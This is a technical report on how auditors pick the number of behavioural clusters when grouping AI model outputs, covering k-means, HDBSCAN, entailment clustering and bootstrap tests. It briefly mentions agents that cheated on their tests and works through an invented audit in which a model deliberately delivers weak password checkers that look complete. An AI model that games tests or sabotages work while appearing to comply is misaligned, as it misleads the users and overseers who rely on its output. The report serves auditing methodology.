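# Choosing how many behavioural clusters to report when auditing AI model outputs

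## How auditors group responses and where the number comes from

Cluster analysis is a family of statistical methods for sorting items into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Auditors of AI models gather thousands of answers from a model, sort them with clustering software, and report each group as something the model tends to do, such as refusing a request or inventing a source. The number of groups, called k, depends on settings the auditor picks, so two auditors with the same outputs can report different numbers of behaviours.

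In this report, a response is one output of the audited model, whether an answer, a turn in a conversation, or the log of everything an AI agent did during a task. A cluster is a set of responses, or of descriptions of them, that a procedure has grouped as similar. A behavioural mode is a distinct way the model tends to act. Auditors want their clusters to match modes, but the software does not guarantee that they will.

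### Why auditors group responses at all

Most tests of AI models start from a list of things to look for. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule). They found that 170 (81%) test only for risks the designers had defined beforehand, 33 look for new instances of a familiar kind of risk, and only two look for behaviour nobody had foreseen. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed test detects only what its designers built it to measure, so it can miss an unexpected change between two versions of a model.

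Scores also don't show why an agent passed or failed. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. A pass rate counts every unsuccessful attempt as the same kind of failure, but the transcripts showed that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents gave up on hard tasks, and about 30% of their messages called the task unsolvable or something similar. These failures don't necessarily mean that the agents lacked the skill. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how staff used AI tools to search transcripts and found agents that had cheated on their tests.

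Reading all 6,390 transcripts to find unlisted behaviours would be impractical, because many were as long as a novel. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories fixed in advance, can process that much text, but they too miss behaviours that aren't on the list. Auditors need a way to find patterns that nobody has named yet, and there is some evidence that software can do this. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had language models read agent logs and write their own set of categories, revising it until it stopped growing. Across six collections of logs, the resulting categories covered 73% to 91% of the failure types that human annotators had listed, plus some that the annotators had missed. Clustering has the same aim but takes less computation, because a language model need not read every log.

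### From prompts to named clusters

The auditor first chooses prompts and collects the responses. Kempf and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, though they clustered differences between two models rather than single responses. A behaviour that none of the chosen prompts brings out cannot form a cluster.

Auditors next choose a representation, the form in which the software compares responses. The most common is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report on a system for monitoring agents, embeds each step of an agent's log directly. Other auditors first ask a language model for a short description of the text and embed that. *TraceDance* (2026) does this for 20,000 sessions of two agent products, using one phrase for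 the subject area and another for the type of task. It follows Clio, an earlier system from the AI company Anthropic. Auditors can also use numbers measured from behaviour. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), an experiment in which agents competed for a shared resource, represents each agent by six measurements, including how often it asked for the resource and how long it went without it.

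An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and some grouping methods work poorly with that many. Auditors therefore often reduce the count first, typically with a technique that *UMAP* (2018) introduced. UMAP describes each point with only a few numbers and is designed to keep it near its original neighbours. It does not fully preserve how densely the points are packed, and it can split one group into two.

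The software then forms the groups, by one of the methods below, and a language model names them. In Dar's simplest pipeline, the model receives only a small sample from each cluster, so a name can fit the sample but not the rest of the cluster. The naming instructions also affect the names. *Evalet* (2025), a tool for examining fragments of model output, prompts its language model to write a one-sentence summary that sets the group apart from the others, then a name of at most ten words. This instruction is reasonable, but it pushes the model to give every cluster a distinct-sounding name, even when one behaviour is split across two clusters. Reading some of the raw material helps, and the AI Security Institute advises analysts to inspect at least a few transcripts by hand before going further.

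Finally, the auditor reports each cluster's name and prevalence, meaning its share of the responses. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, for example, 74 of 154 agents (48.1%) fall into "Opportunistic", one of three clusters. A second grouping method divided the agents into three groups in a similar way. This supports how the agents were divided more than the number of clusters, because the analyst also chooses how many groups to take from the second method.

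### Three ways to form the groups

Suppose an embedding had one number instead of thousands, and nine responses lay on a line at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 18, 19 and 40. Most people would see a group of three, another group of three with a pair nearby, and an outlier.

With k-means, the auditor sets k in advance. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, describes the steps. The program picks k starting centres, assigns every response to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its responses, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. With k = 3 and starting centres at 1, 11 and 40, the first trio goes to the first centre, the five responses from 11 to 19 go to the second, and the stray goes to the third. The centres then move to 2, 14.6 and 40, and repeating the steps changes nothing.

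The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances from responses to their centres, which here is 55.2. Poor starting centres can produce a much higher total. Starting from centres at 1, 2 and 3, the same program ends with 1 in its own cluster, 2 and 3 in another, and everything else in the third, for a total of 591.3. Analysts usually run k-means several times from different starting centres and keep the result with the lowest total. They cannot choose k this way, because an extra cluster can always lower the total until it reaches zero, when every response has its own cluster.

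Published values of k are often round numbers. *TraceDance* uses 20 for subject areas and 20 for task types. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 10 to group descriptions of how models differ.

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each response in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left, recording the merges as a tree. If the distance between two clusters is the gap between their nearest members, the neighbours in the example merge at distance 1, the pair joins the second trio at 5, the first trio joins them at 8, and the stray joins last, at 21. The tree contains a grouping for every number of clusters from nine down to one, except the numbers skipped when several merges happen at the same distance. The auditor chooses a grouping by cutting the tree, either at a chosen distance or at a height that gives a chosen k.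 Other definitions of distance between clusters give different trees. Ward's method, for instance, makes the merge that least increases the total squared distance that k-means also tries to keep small.

HDBSCAN does not require the auditor to choose k. It looks for dense groups of points separated by sparse regions. It first increases the distances between points in sparse regions and all other points, then builds a tree much like the one above and works down from the top. At each split, it checks whether both parts reach the minimum cluster size set by the auditor. If one part is too small, its points drop out and the larger part continues as the same cluster. If both are large enough, the method keeps either the parent cluster or its parts, whichever persists better. It labels points outside all the clusters it keeps as "noise".

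HDBSCAN calculates a cluster's persistence by taking, for each member, 1 divided by the distance at which the member leaves the cluster, subtracting 1 divided by the distance at which the cluster first split off, and adding up the results. In the example, the five responses from 11 to 19 form a cluster that splits off at distance 8 and breaks into a trio and a pair at distance 5, so its score is 5 × (1/5 − 1/8) = 0.375. The trio and the pair hold together down to distance 1, so their combined score is 5 × (1 − 1/5) = 4. Because this is higher, HDBSCAN reports the trio and the pair separately when the minimum cluster size is 2. When the minimum is 3, the pair is too small to be its own cluster, and its responses stay in the larger cluster as loose members.

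Different settings group the nine responses as follows. The k-means results come from the best run, and the HDBSCAN results use the least demanding measure of density.

| Method | Setting | Clusters | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | k = 2 | 1–19; 40 | none |
| k-means | k = 3 | 1–3; 11–19; 40 | none |
| k-means | k = 4 | 1–3; 11–13; 18–19; 40 | none |
| Hierarchical | cut at distance 10 | 1–19; 40 | none |
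| Hierarchical | cut at distance 6 | 1–3; 11–19; 40 | none |
| Hierarchical | cut at distance 4 | 1–3; 11–13; 18–19; 40 | none |
| HDBSCAN | minimum size 2 | 1–3; 11–13; 18–19 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN | minimum size 3 | 1–3; 11–19 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN | minimum size 4 | none | all nine |

The stray response causes the most trouble for k-means, which has to assign every response to a cluster. At k = 2, it gives the stray its own cluster and groups the other eight together. HDBSCAN labels the stray as noise, but if the minimum cluster size is even slightly too high, it labels all the other responses as noise too.

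### What the minimum size and UMAP do to real data

An auditor who uses HDBSCAN still influences the number of clusters through a granularity setting, meaning any setting that controls how fine a grouping is. The library's guide to hdbscan settings shows this on images of handwritten digits. Raising the minimum cluster size from 15 to 30 merges some clusters, and at 60 only two remain, with most of the images labelled as noise. This is partly because a second setting, which controls how dense a region must be to form a cluster, rises with the minimum size by default. With the minimum size kept at 60 but the density setting lowered to 1, most images landed in clusters again.

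*When Agents Talk* (2026) analysed 4,943 much-discussed posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It reduced the posts to ten dimensions with UMAP and grouped them with HDBSCAN, using a minimum cluster size of 10 and a density setting of 3. A theme therefore needed at least ten posts, about 0.2% of the total, to form its own cluster.

Running UMAP first can change the outcome more than either of these settings. The UMAP documentation reports a test on another set of handwritten digits, which are known to fall into ten groups. Without UMAP, after a milder reduction to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN placed only 17% of the images in clusters. With UMAP and the same HDBSCAN settings, it placed 99%. The resulting clusters scored 0.92 against the true digits on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings (1 means identical and about 0 means no better than chance).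 K-means scored only 0.37 on the raw images even with k set correctly to 10, so getting the number of clusters right doesn't guarantee that the groups are right.

It is uncertain how far this applies to audits. The digits are labelled, so a tester can check whether UMAP has separated real groups or split one in two, but responses from a language model have no labels to check against. Dar, whose company runs such a system on its own agents, concedes that the settings are hard to choose and that long passages of code can obscure the features an analyst cares about.

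### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor sends a model 300 requests, each for a program that checks a company's passwords for weaknesses. The model complies with 180 requests and delivers a sound program each time. It refuses another 90. In the remaining 30 cases it appears to comply but deliberately delivers a poor program, which runs and looks finished but misses most of the weak passwords.

The auditor does not know these figures and has only the 300 texts. With k = 2, the software might return 210 responses (70%) that supply a program and 90 (30%) that refuse. With k = 3, it might separate out the 30 weak programs, or it might equally keep the 210 together and divide the refusals into curt and apologetic ones. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 40 could not return the 30 as a separate cluster, whatever the representation. Each of these groupings would produce a table of names and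 percentages, so the auditor would still have to decide how many behaviours to report.

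## When two responses count as the same behaviour

The auditor chooses what the software will compare before k has any effect, and that choice can change both the number of clusters and their contents. In the password audit, software that compares the programs' text may well group the 30 poor programs with the sound ones because their text is similar. If the auditor instead runs every program on a list of known weak passwords and compares the results, those results immediately separate the 30 poor programs from the sound ones.

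### Four representations

An embedding represents a whole response as a single point. Subject, wording, length and language all affect where the point lies, and the distance between two points does not show which of these factors produced it.

With described features, a language model reads each response and writes short phrases about it, such as "refuses politely" or "gives code without comments". The software then compares the phrases. A response can have many features, whereas an embedding gives it only one position.

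Mutual entailment works well for comparing answers to the same question. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A language model checks whether each of two answers entails the other, and the software groups them if both checks pass. This usually gives a yes or no rather than a distance.

A pass/fail record leaves out the text of the responses. *FailureScope* (2026), for instance, groups tasks by which of 18 models pass or fail them. Like a pass rate, such a record does not distinguish a refusal from any other failure.

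### Topic against behaviour

Suppose a model receives two requests about passwords and two about medicines, and refuses one of each.

| | Passwords | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | "I can't help with a password checker." | "I can't help with doses." |
| Complies | supplies a password checker | supplies a dose |

Grouping by topic puts the refusal to write a password checker with the password checker, while grouping by behaviour puts it with the other refusal. Both groupings have two clusters, but no two responses share a cluster in both. If an audit reported only "two behaviours", readers couldn't tell which grouping it had used.

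Auditors usually want responses grouped by behaviour, but there is some reason to think that embeddings of whole responses tend to group them by subject. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, assumes that every document is a mixture of hidden topics and shows that documents in the same embedding cluster then have similar mixtures. The paper applies this to economic descriptions of 363 American metropolitan areas, not to AI audits. A "topic" in this kind of statistics is a set of words that tend to occur together, so stock phrases of refusal could also form one. Short refusals consisting mostly of these phrases might well cluster together whatever the request, while a long refusal that discusses the request in detail would probably be grouped with other texts on its subject.

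*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* offers more direct evidence. Ordinary embeddings grouped texts by topic, and so did embeddings from a model that accepts instructions about what to focus on. The paper's alternative runs each text through a "reader" language model, then uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the reader's internal activity into a long list of features, many of which a person can name. The software records each feature's highest value in the text. An analyst can then discard the features about subject matter and cluster on the rest. The researchers used this method to group texts along an axis they had chosen. However, the analyst has to know which axis matters, which is harder when looking for behaviours nobody has foreseen.

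Agent logs raise the same problem, because the same error can occur in different tasks and similar failures can have different causes. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures, therefore embeds a text that combines a summary of the failure with its cause, trigger, task stage and corrective action, rather than the raw log. This should bring failures with the same cause closer together if the language model diagnosed the cause correctly.

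### Letting one response have many features

A short exploratory project in 2026 applied the feature approach to 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini models. The researchers split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's "thoughts" (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its responses. A language model read each piece separately and listed 10 to 20 notable features. The researchers then embedded every feature and clustered the features separately for users, thoughts and responses. A language model named each cluster in about five words, based on 100 randomly chosen features from that cluster.

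Because the software clusters features rather than whole responses, one response can belong to a dozen clusters. A refusal to write a password checker can count under both "refusals" and "passwords", so the auditor does not have to decide in advance whether to group responses by topic or by behaviour. The clusters' prevalences can then add up to far more than 100%, and the auditor can no longer tell from the number of clusters how many groups of responses there are.

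The researchers report 20,000 user, thought and response features. Listing at least 10 for each of three pieces in 100,000 transcripts would produce at least 3 million, so the figure presumably counts clusters. *TraceDance* used 20 clusters for subject areas. Part of the difference comes from the researchers' prompt, which asked for few duplicates and for features that fit more than a few examples but not nearly all of them. These instructions affect how fine-grained the features are, but they don't specify a value of k. The prompt's examples ranged from flattery and awareness of being tested to emojis, typing errors and the subject of the conversation, so the features included both behaviours and topics.

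The researchers had a language model rate the clusters, ten at a time, for how much they would interest a safety researcher. Several of the interesting ones came from the audited model's thoughts. One was about how much text the model could still produce, another was about whether a scenario was real or role-play, and in a third the model got stuck in a loop. Clusters with middling and low ratings also seemed coherent to the researchers, who did not compare the method with others.

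The researchers also tested whether features of the user's turns predict what the model does. For the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters, they trained a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, in this case which user features were present. They scored the predictions on separate data with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are predicted) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

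Most clusters were hard to predict. The five most predictable response clusters were HTTP status codes (0.89), Portuguese (0.85), three-dimensional coordinates (0.84), final answers in a box (0.80) and Korean (0.78). The user's message almost entirely determines all of these, as when someone writes in Portuguese and gets a reply in Portuguese. The most predictable thought cluster was estimating someone's age (0.78), and the fifth most predictable scored only 0.53.

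These results could mean that much of the model's behaviour doesn't follow from the request in any simple way, which would be a reason to cluster responses separately from prompts. They could also reflect noise in the features. A language model that lists at most 20 features will leave out some that apply, and these are then recorded as absent. Even without this noise, rare features are hard to predict. If a feature occurs in 1% of transcripts, a predictor that finds 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others has an F1 of only 0.42.

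### Grouping answers that imply each other

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced bidirectional entailment clustering to measure how unsure a model is of an answer. A model that replies "Paris" and "It's Paris" to the same question has given the same answer in different words. The procedure takes a question and a list of sampled answers, and groups the answers that mean the same thing.

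1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. With the question attached to both, a classifier decides whether the old answer entails the new one and whether the new one entails the old.
3. If the classifier returns "entailment" both times, add the new answer to that cluster.
4. If not, try the next cluster. If none matches, start a new cluster with this answer.
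5. Repeat from step 2 until no answers remain.

The auditor never sets k, the final number of clusters. Instead, the strictness of the classifier controls how finely responses are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two collections of questions, and the classifier agreed with them about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other. The classifier's accuracy fell to 61% when they made the model's sampling so random that many answers were nonsense.

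If no two answers match, the procedure has to compare every pair, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 answers and about 12 million for the 4,943 posts in *When Agents Talk*. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which groups factual claims, saves time by comparing each claim only with those whose embeddings are most similar. It may therefore never compare two claims that have the same meaning but distant embeddings.

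*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used the approach to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Auditors soon adopted it. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave each of five models 360 prompts on twelve sensitive topics and collected six responses per prompt. The audit looks for cases where a model gives nearly the same answer every time and most other models disagree.

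The audit measures uniformity by semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of a prompt's responses in each cluster. Six responses in one cluster have an entropy of 0. One prompt about immigration produced four clusters and an entropy of 1.33, which fits sizes of two, two, one and one. The audit flags a case only if the entropy is at most 0.3. With six responses, the smallest entropy above 0 is 0.45, for a split of five and one, so a single response in a separate cluster rules a case out.

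The same arithmetic explains the results Min and colleagues got when they varied the threshold. The audit flagged 14 cases at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then 17 at 0.5 and 0.6, and 25 at 0.8. The count is constant up to 0.4 because no grouping of six responses has an entropy between 0 and 0.45, so it is not evidence of robustness. The count rises again at 0.8 because splits of four and two (0.64) and three and three (0.69) fall below that threshold.

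### When A matches B and B matches C

Comparing a new answer with only one member of each cluster is safe if sameness is transitive, meaning that whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Perfect entailment has this property. Real judges are looser. Suppose a user asks for the password program and the model gives these three responses:

- A: "I won't write this program."
- B: "I won't write this program, but it would check each password against a list of common ones."
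- C: "It would check each password against a list of common ones."

The number of clusters can depend on the order in which responses are processed, even when the judgements stay the same. A lenient judge might match response A with B because both refuse, and B with C because both explain the method, but not A with C. If the procedure takes them in the order A, B, C, then B joins A's cluster, but C is compared only with A, fails to match and starts a second cluster. If it takes B first, A and C both match B, and there is only one cluster.

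Other rules for joining a cluster handle the chain differently. The table gives the number of clusters for each position of B in the order.

| A response joins a cluster if it matches | B first | B second | B last |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cluster's first member | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| any member | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| every member | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| any member, and clusters merge if a response links them | 1 | 1 | 1 |

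Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might depend on the order of comparison. They inspected the output and found no noticeable problem, though the answers were mostly short replies to factual questions. Longer responses can partly overlap, as A, B and C do. Min and colleagues still assume transitivity for discussions of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on subjects such as vaccination and immigration.

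*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) fixes the order by starting with the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. This makes the count repeatable, but the method still assumes transitivity and would still produce two clusters if A were the most probable answer. For each pair of answers, several versions of a model estimate the probability that the two agree. The method forms its main clusters from the lowest estimate, then links clusters into a coarser grouping if the highest estimate is at least one half. An auditor could report both counts as a range.

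*What and Whose Knowledge?* uses the any-member rule and then splits the larger clusters with a density-based method. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses the merging rule because a language model's judgements of similarity may not be transitive. This rule produces what statisticians call connected components, which don't depend on the order of comparison. However, one mistaken match can join two large groups. Two groups of 30 responses have 900 pairs between them, and if the judge wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 of those pairs, independently, the groups would merge about 59% of the time. *ProbeAgent* guards against this by also checking the overall similarity of each group.

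Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, measured how this affects an audit. They showed images on 19 topics to six models that accept pictures, pooled all 60 responses to each combination of image and prompt, and grouped the responses into connected components based on mutual entailment. Their audit flagged 142 cases in which one model was both unusually uniform and unlike the others. Under a stricter clustering rule it flagged 138, and 18 of the 20 most suspicious cases stayed the same. Chains of matches therefore seem to have affected mainly borderline cases. This is weaker evidence that the number of clusters is stable, since two rules can flag the same cases while dividing the responses differently.

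### Whether entailment captures sameness of fact

Even without chains, a judge may compare two responses on the wrong criterion. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that splitting paraphrases makes a model look less certain than it is. Merging different answers makes it look more certain. In an audit, splitting would add behaviours to the count, and merging would hide some.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual judges on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers, with these average similarities:

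| Pair of answers | Judge | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| same fact, very different lengths | entailment | 0.29 |
| same fact, full sentence and bare name | entailment | 0.27 |
| same wording, key fact changed | embedding | 0.91 |

The entailment judge tends to separate answers that should be together. "It is Paris" and a longer sentence naming Paris as the capital of France give the same answer, but a strict judge may find that the short one does not entail the extra information in the longer one. The embedding places different answers, such as "Paris" and "Madrid", close together because the rest of the sentence is the same. These figures don't contradict the 93% to 95% accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues found, because Hoche and colleagues selected pairs likely to cause errors.

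On less selective tests, neither entailment nor embeddings are clearly better. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with human ones. Two entailment methods and an embedding method scored within about 0.11 of each other on every measure of agreement, and none led on all of them. In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) used both approaches to detect invented answers to questions about medical images. Embeddings often worked better, but entailment did better on longer, sentence-length answers.

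Hoche and colleagues also trained an embedding model as a replacement. They sampled several answers to each question from a language model, had another model mark them as right or wrong, and trained the embedding model to place two right answers closer together than a right and a wrong one. The embedding model takes the question as input along with each answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters. Two answers go into the same cluster if their similarity exceeds 0.5.

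The researchers tested whether semantic entropy was higher for questions the model got wrong. Its average score across 18 combinations of model and question set rose from 0.61 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers used the new comparison in seven existing methods, it improved 120 of 126 results. This is good evidence that the choice of judge matters, although the test measures how well the clusters predict errors rather than whether the clusters are right.

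The training seems harder to apply to behaviours. It relies on any two right answers to a factual question saying the same thing, whereas no answer key shows whether a curt refusal and an apologetic one are the same behaviour. An auditor could train a similar model on pairs that people had labelled as the same or different, but the labellers' idea of a behaviour would then determine how finely the model divided behaviours.

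### One kind of refusal or three

Refusals are a weak point for entailment judges. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and the most common error was to put wordy refusals in separate groups. An auditor relying on such a judge could report several kinds of refusal that differ only in their explanations.

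Some refusals may differ enough to deserve separate clusters. In the VISTA audit, two models often refused to answer questions about pictures of people. Liao and colleagues sorted these refusals into empty responses, safety disclaimers and explicit refusals, and averaged the rates over five demographic groups.

| Model | Empty | Safety disclaimer | Explicit refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
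| Qwen2-VL | 8.3% | 21.6% | 10.4% | 40.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7.4% | 12.8% | 37.2% | 57.4% |

If all three count as one behaviour, Phi-3.5-Vision shows it more often, but if safety disclaimers are counted separately, Qwen2-VL gives them more often. An empty response has no words to embed and makes no claim that could entail another, so software that compares text has little basis for grouping it with the other refusals, even though the user gets no answer in either case.

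## Whether a true number of behaviours exists

The empty answers, disclaimers and explicit refusals in the VISTA audit could count as one behaviour or three. An auditor who looks for the correct k assumes that such questions have a right answer. That assumption rests on three premises:

1. The model has separate behavioural modes, so its responses fall into distinct kinds.
2. The representation keeps those kinds apart.
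3. The clustering procedure finds the groups that the representation contains.

If all three hold, the correct number of clusters is the number of modes. Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold.

### Whether the model has separate modes

In the password audit, refusing and complying look like separate behaviours, because a response either contains a program or doesn't. It is less clear whether writing a sound program and writing a poor one are separate too. If sound programs caught at least 95% of weak passwords and poor ones at most 20%, clustering software could detect the gap. If catch rates were spread across the whole range from 5% to 100%, the auditor would have to choose where sabotage begins. Flattery and hedging probably vary by degree, as in the second case.

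Modes can also be nested. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives an example from biology, where data may cluster by subspecies, species or family. A biologist who wants to find species has to decide how similar members of a species must be. Likewise, curt refusals and apologetic refusals may each be a real kind of response, and so may refusals as a whole. The first premise could therefore be true without implying a unique count.

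### Whether the representation keeps them apart

An embedding that groups responses by topic can hide a real mode of behaviour. A representation can also make weak groups look strong, particularly when reduced to a two-dimensional plot. Many analysts make these plots with t-SNE, which, like UMAP, tries to keep each point near its original neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that for any clearly clustered dataset, another dataset with almost no separation between its clusters produces exactly the same t-SNE plots.

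t-SNE gives the same result if the same amount is added to every squared distance, so its plot can show separate clusters that are barely separated in the original embedding. Suppose responses in two groups lie at distance 1 from members of their own group and 3 from members of the other. The silhouette, a common measure of separation that runs from -1 to 1, takes an item's average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracts its average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two. Here it is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns 1 and 9 into 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44 and the silhouette falls to 0.04, but the plot does not change. An auditor can catch this by calculating the silhouette from the original embedding instead of the plot.

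t-SNE can also hide structure. Bergam and colleagues made two clear clusters vanish from a plot by adding a single point at the centre of the data, and found that t-SNE often draws distant outliers inside a larger cluster. The second error probably matters more in an audit, since a rare and unusual behaviour may be exactly what the auditor hopes to see. The plots still carry some information: earlier proofs established that t-SNE does show round, well-separated clusters when the data contain them.

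### What Kleinberg's theorem rules out

Even a perfect representation needs a procedure that finds its groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered procedures that take the distances between items and return a single grouping, choosing k along the way. The theorem concerns three conditions that such a procedure might reasonably meet:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
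- **Richness:** for every possible grouping of the items, some set of distances leads the procedure to return it.
- **Consistency:** if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart, the grouping stays the same.

No clustering procedure can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together. If one did, then by richness it would return one cluster for some set of distances A and two clusters for another set B. If we shrink all the distances in B by the same factor until each is smaller than the matching distance in A, scale invariance requires the procedure to still return two clusters. But moving the members of A's single cluster closer together could produce the same shrunken distances, so consistency requires the procedure to return one cluster, which is a contradiction.

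The three stopping rules for hierarchical clustering below give the same three clusters (1–3, 11–19 and 40) on the nine responses from the earlier example, but each violates a different condition.

| Stop merging | Condition violated | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| when three clusters remain | richness | evenly spaced responses would also give three clusters |
| when the next gap exceeds 6 | scale invariance | multiplying every distance by ten leaves every response alone |
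| when the next gap exceeds a fifth of the largest distance | consistency | moving the stray from 40 to 100 merges the other eight |

The theorem concerns how a procedure behaves across all possible distances, so it does not show that a particular set of responses lacks real groups. It also does not apply to an auditor who fixes k in advance, because doing so gives up richness. Merging nearest neighbours until k clusters remain meets the other two conditions.

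Critics have mostly attacked consistency. Moving the members of a cluster closer together can leave two tight groups inside it, which the procedure is not allowed to separate under this condition. According to *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022), the conditions were controversial from the start, and consistency contradicts itself in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, where analysts normally use k-means. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) describes two repairs. One requires the longer distances within a cluster to shrink by a larger percentage than the shorter ones, which prevents new tight groups from forming. The other lets a tightened cluster split and drops the grouping in which every item is alone from the richness condition. Some procedures then meet all the revised conditions.

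*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) keeps close versions of the original conditions but applies them to a tree of nested clusters instead of a single grouping. A tree can keep the old cluster and also show the two tight groups inside it. Infinitely many methods meet these conditions, including a form of nearest-neighbour merging that can join more than two clusters at once. Similar forms of Ward's method and several other common methods do not meet them.

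The methods that pass can disagree about finer divisions, but they all retain sufficiently well-separated clusters. This supports the view that some groups exist in the data regardless of the analyst's choice of method. It doesn't determine k, because an auditor who wants a single number still has to choose where to cut the tree.

### True for which purpose

Hennig argues that no single definition of a true cluster suits every purpose. Researchers with a "realist" aim want to discover groups that exist whether or not anyone looks for them, while those with a "constructive" aim want to divide the data usefully, as a company might divide its customers for marketing. Even realists have to say what counts as a real group, because the same data can contain several kinds.

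Hennig's example is a set of points drawn from five bell-shaped sources, two of which share a centre. Counting sources gives five clusters, counting peaks in the density of the points gives four, and counting separate dense regions at a suitable cut-off gives three. K-means with k = 5 also returns five clusters, but they don't match the five sources. More data would not settle which number is right, because sources, peaks and dense regions are different things.

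Data can also support the claim that a distribution has at least three peaks, but never that it has exactly three. Hennig cites a result by the statistician David Donoho that for any distribution, there are others with more peaks that are too similar to it for any amount of data to tell them apart. An auditor can therefore better justify reporting "at least three behaviours" than "three", provided that the peaks correspond to behaviours at all.

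A realist can reply that some data do have gaps. If every refusal in the password audit is a short apology and every other response is a long program, almost any reasonable method will separate them, however the auditor plans to use the result. Hennig accepts much of this and says some distinctions seem impossible to avoid. Clustering with a constructive aim also benefits from finding real groups where they exist. But researchers have to say what they mean by a cluster and should be prepared to revise that definition when the results don't fit.

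The two sides disagree less in practice, since both can accept that refusals and programs are separate groups. Whether to divide the refusals again depends on what the audit is for. Someone checking how often the model declines work needs one category, while someone studying how polite its refusals are needs at least two. These aims can also conflict. Hennig lists 13 properties that people want from clusters and points out that stability is often easier to achieve with few clusters, while making each cluster's members very similar may require many.

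### Testing for no groups at all

The most basic question about the number of clusters, k, is whether it should be 1. K-means with k = 3 returns three clusters even when the data form a single shapeless cloud, and the silhouette can't be used to select k = 1 because it needs a second cluster for comparison. Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, test whether the data have any groups by comparing their clustering with clusterings of artificial data that have none. The gap statistic, a common rule for choosing k, relies on a similar comparison.

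1. Choose a clustering method and a score for how good a grouping is, such as the average silhouette.
2. Build a "null model", a way to generate data that resemble the real data but contain no groups.
3. Generate several hundred artificial datasets from it.
4. Cluster the real data and each artificial dataset in the same way, for every k of interest.
5. Count how many artificial datasets score at least as well as the real one. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of artificial datasets plus 1. A small result (the p-value) is evidence of real groups.

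Hennig and Lin applied the test to a survey of the finances of 17,430 Americans, trying every number of clusters (k) from 2 to 10. The real data scored better overall than all 500 artificial datasets, which had no groups, giving a p-value of 1/501, the smallest possible. The silhouette was highest at k = 2, so the usual rule would select it, but the artificial data scored about as well there. Relative to the artificial data, k = 3 and k = 8 were almost exactly tied for best. The test therefore gave strong evidence that there were groups, but very little evidence of how many.

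A second dataset recorded the daily methadone doses of 314 patients in Taiwan over 180 days. Here the score measured stability, or how well clusters found in one half of the patients predicted those in the other half. With one clustering method, several values of k between 5 and 10 looked significant on their own. When the researchers combined the results for all values of k from 2 to 20, the p-value was 0.475, meaning 237 of the 500 artificial datasets looked at least as clustered as the real one. Two other methods also gave no evidence of groups. At k = 2, artificial data without groups could score above 0.8, a common threshold for a stable grouping, so a stable pair of clusters is weak evidence that two groups exist.

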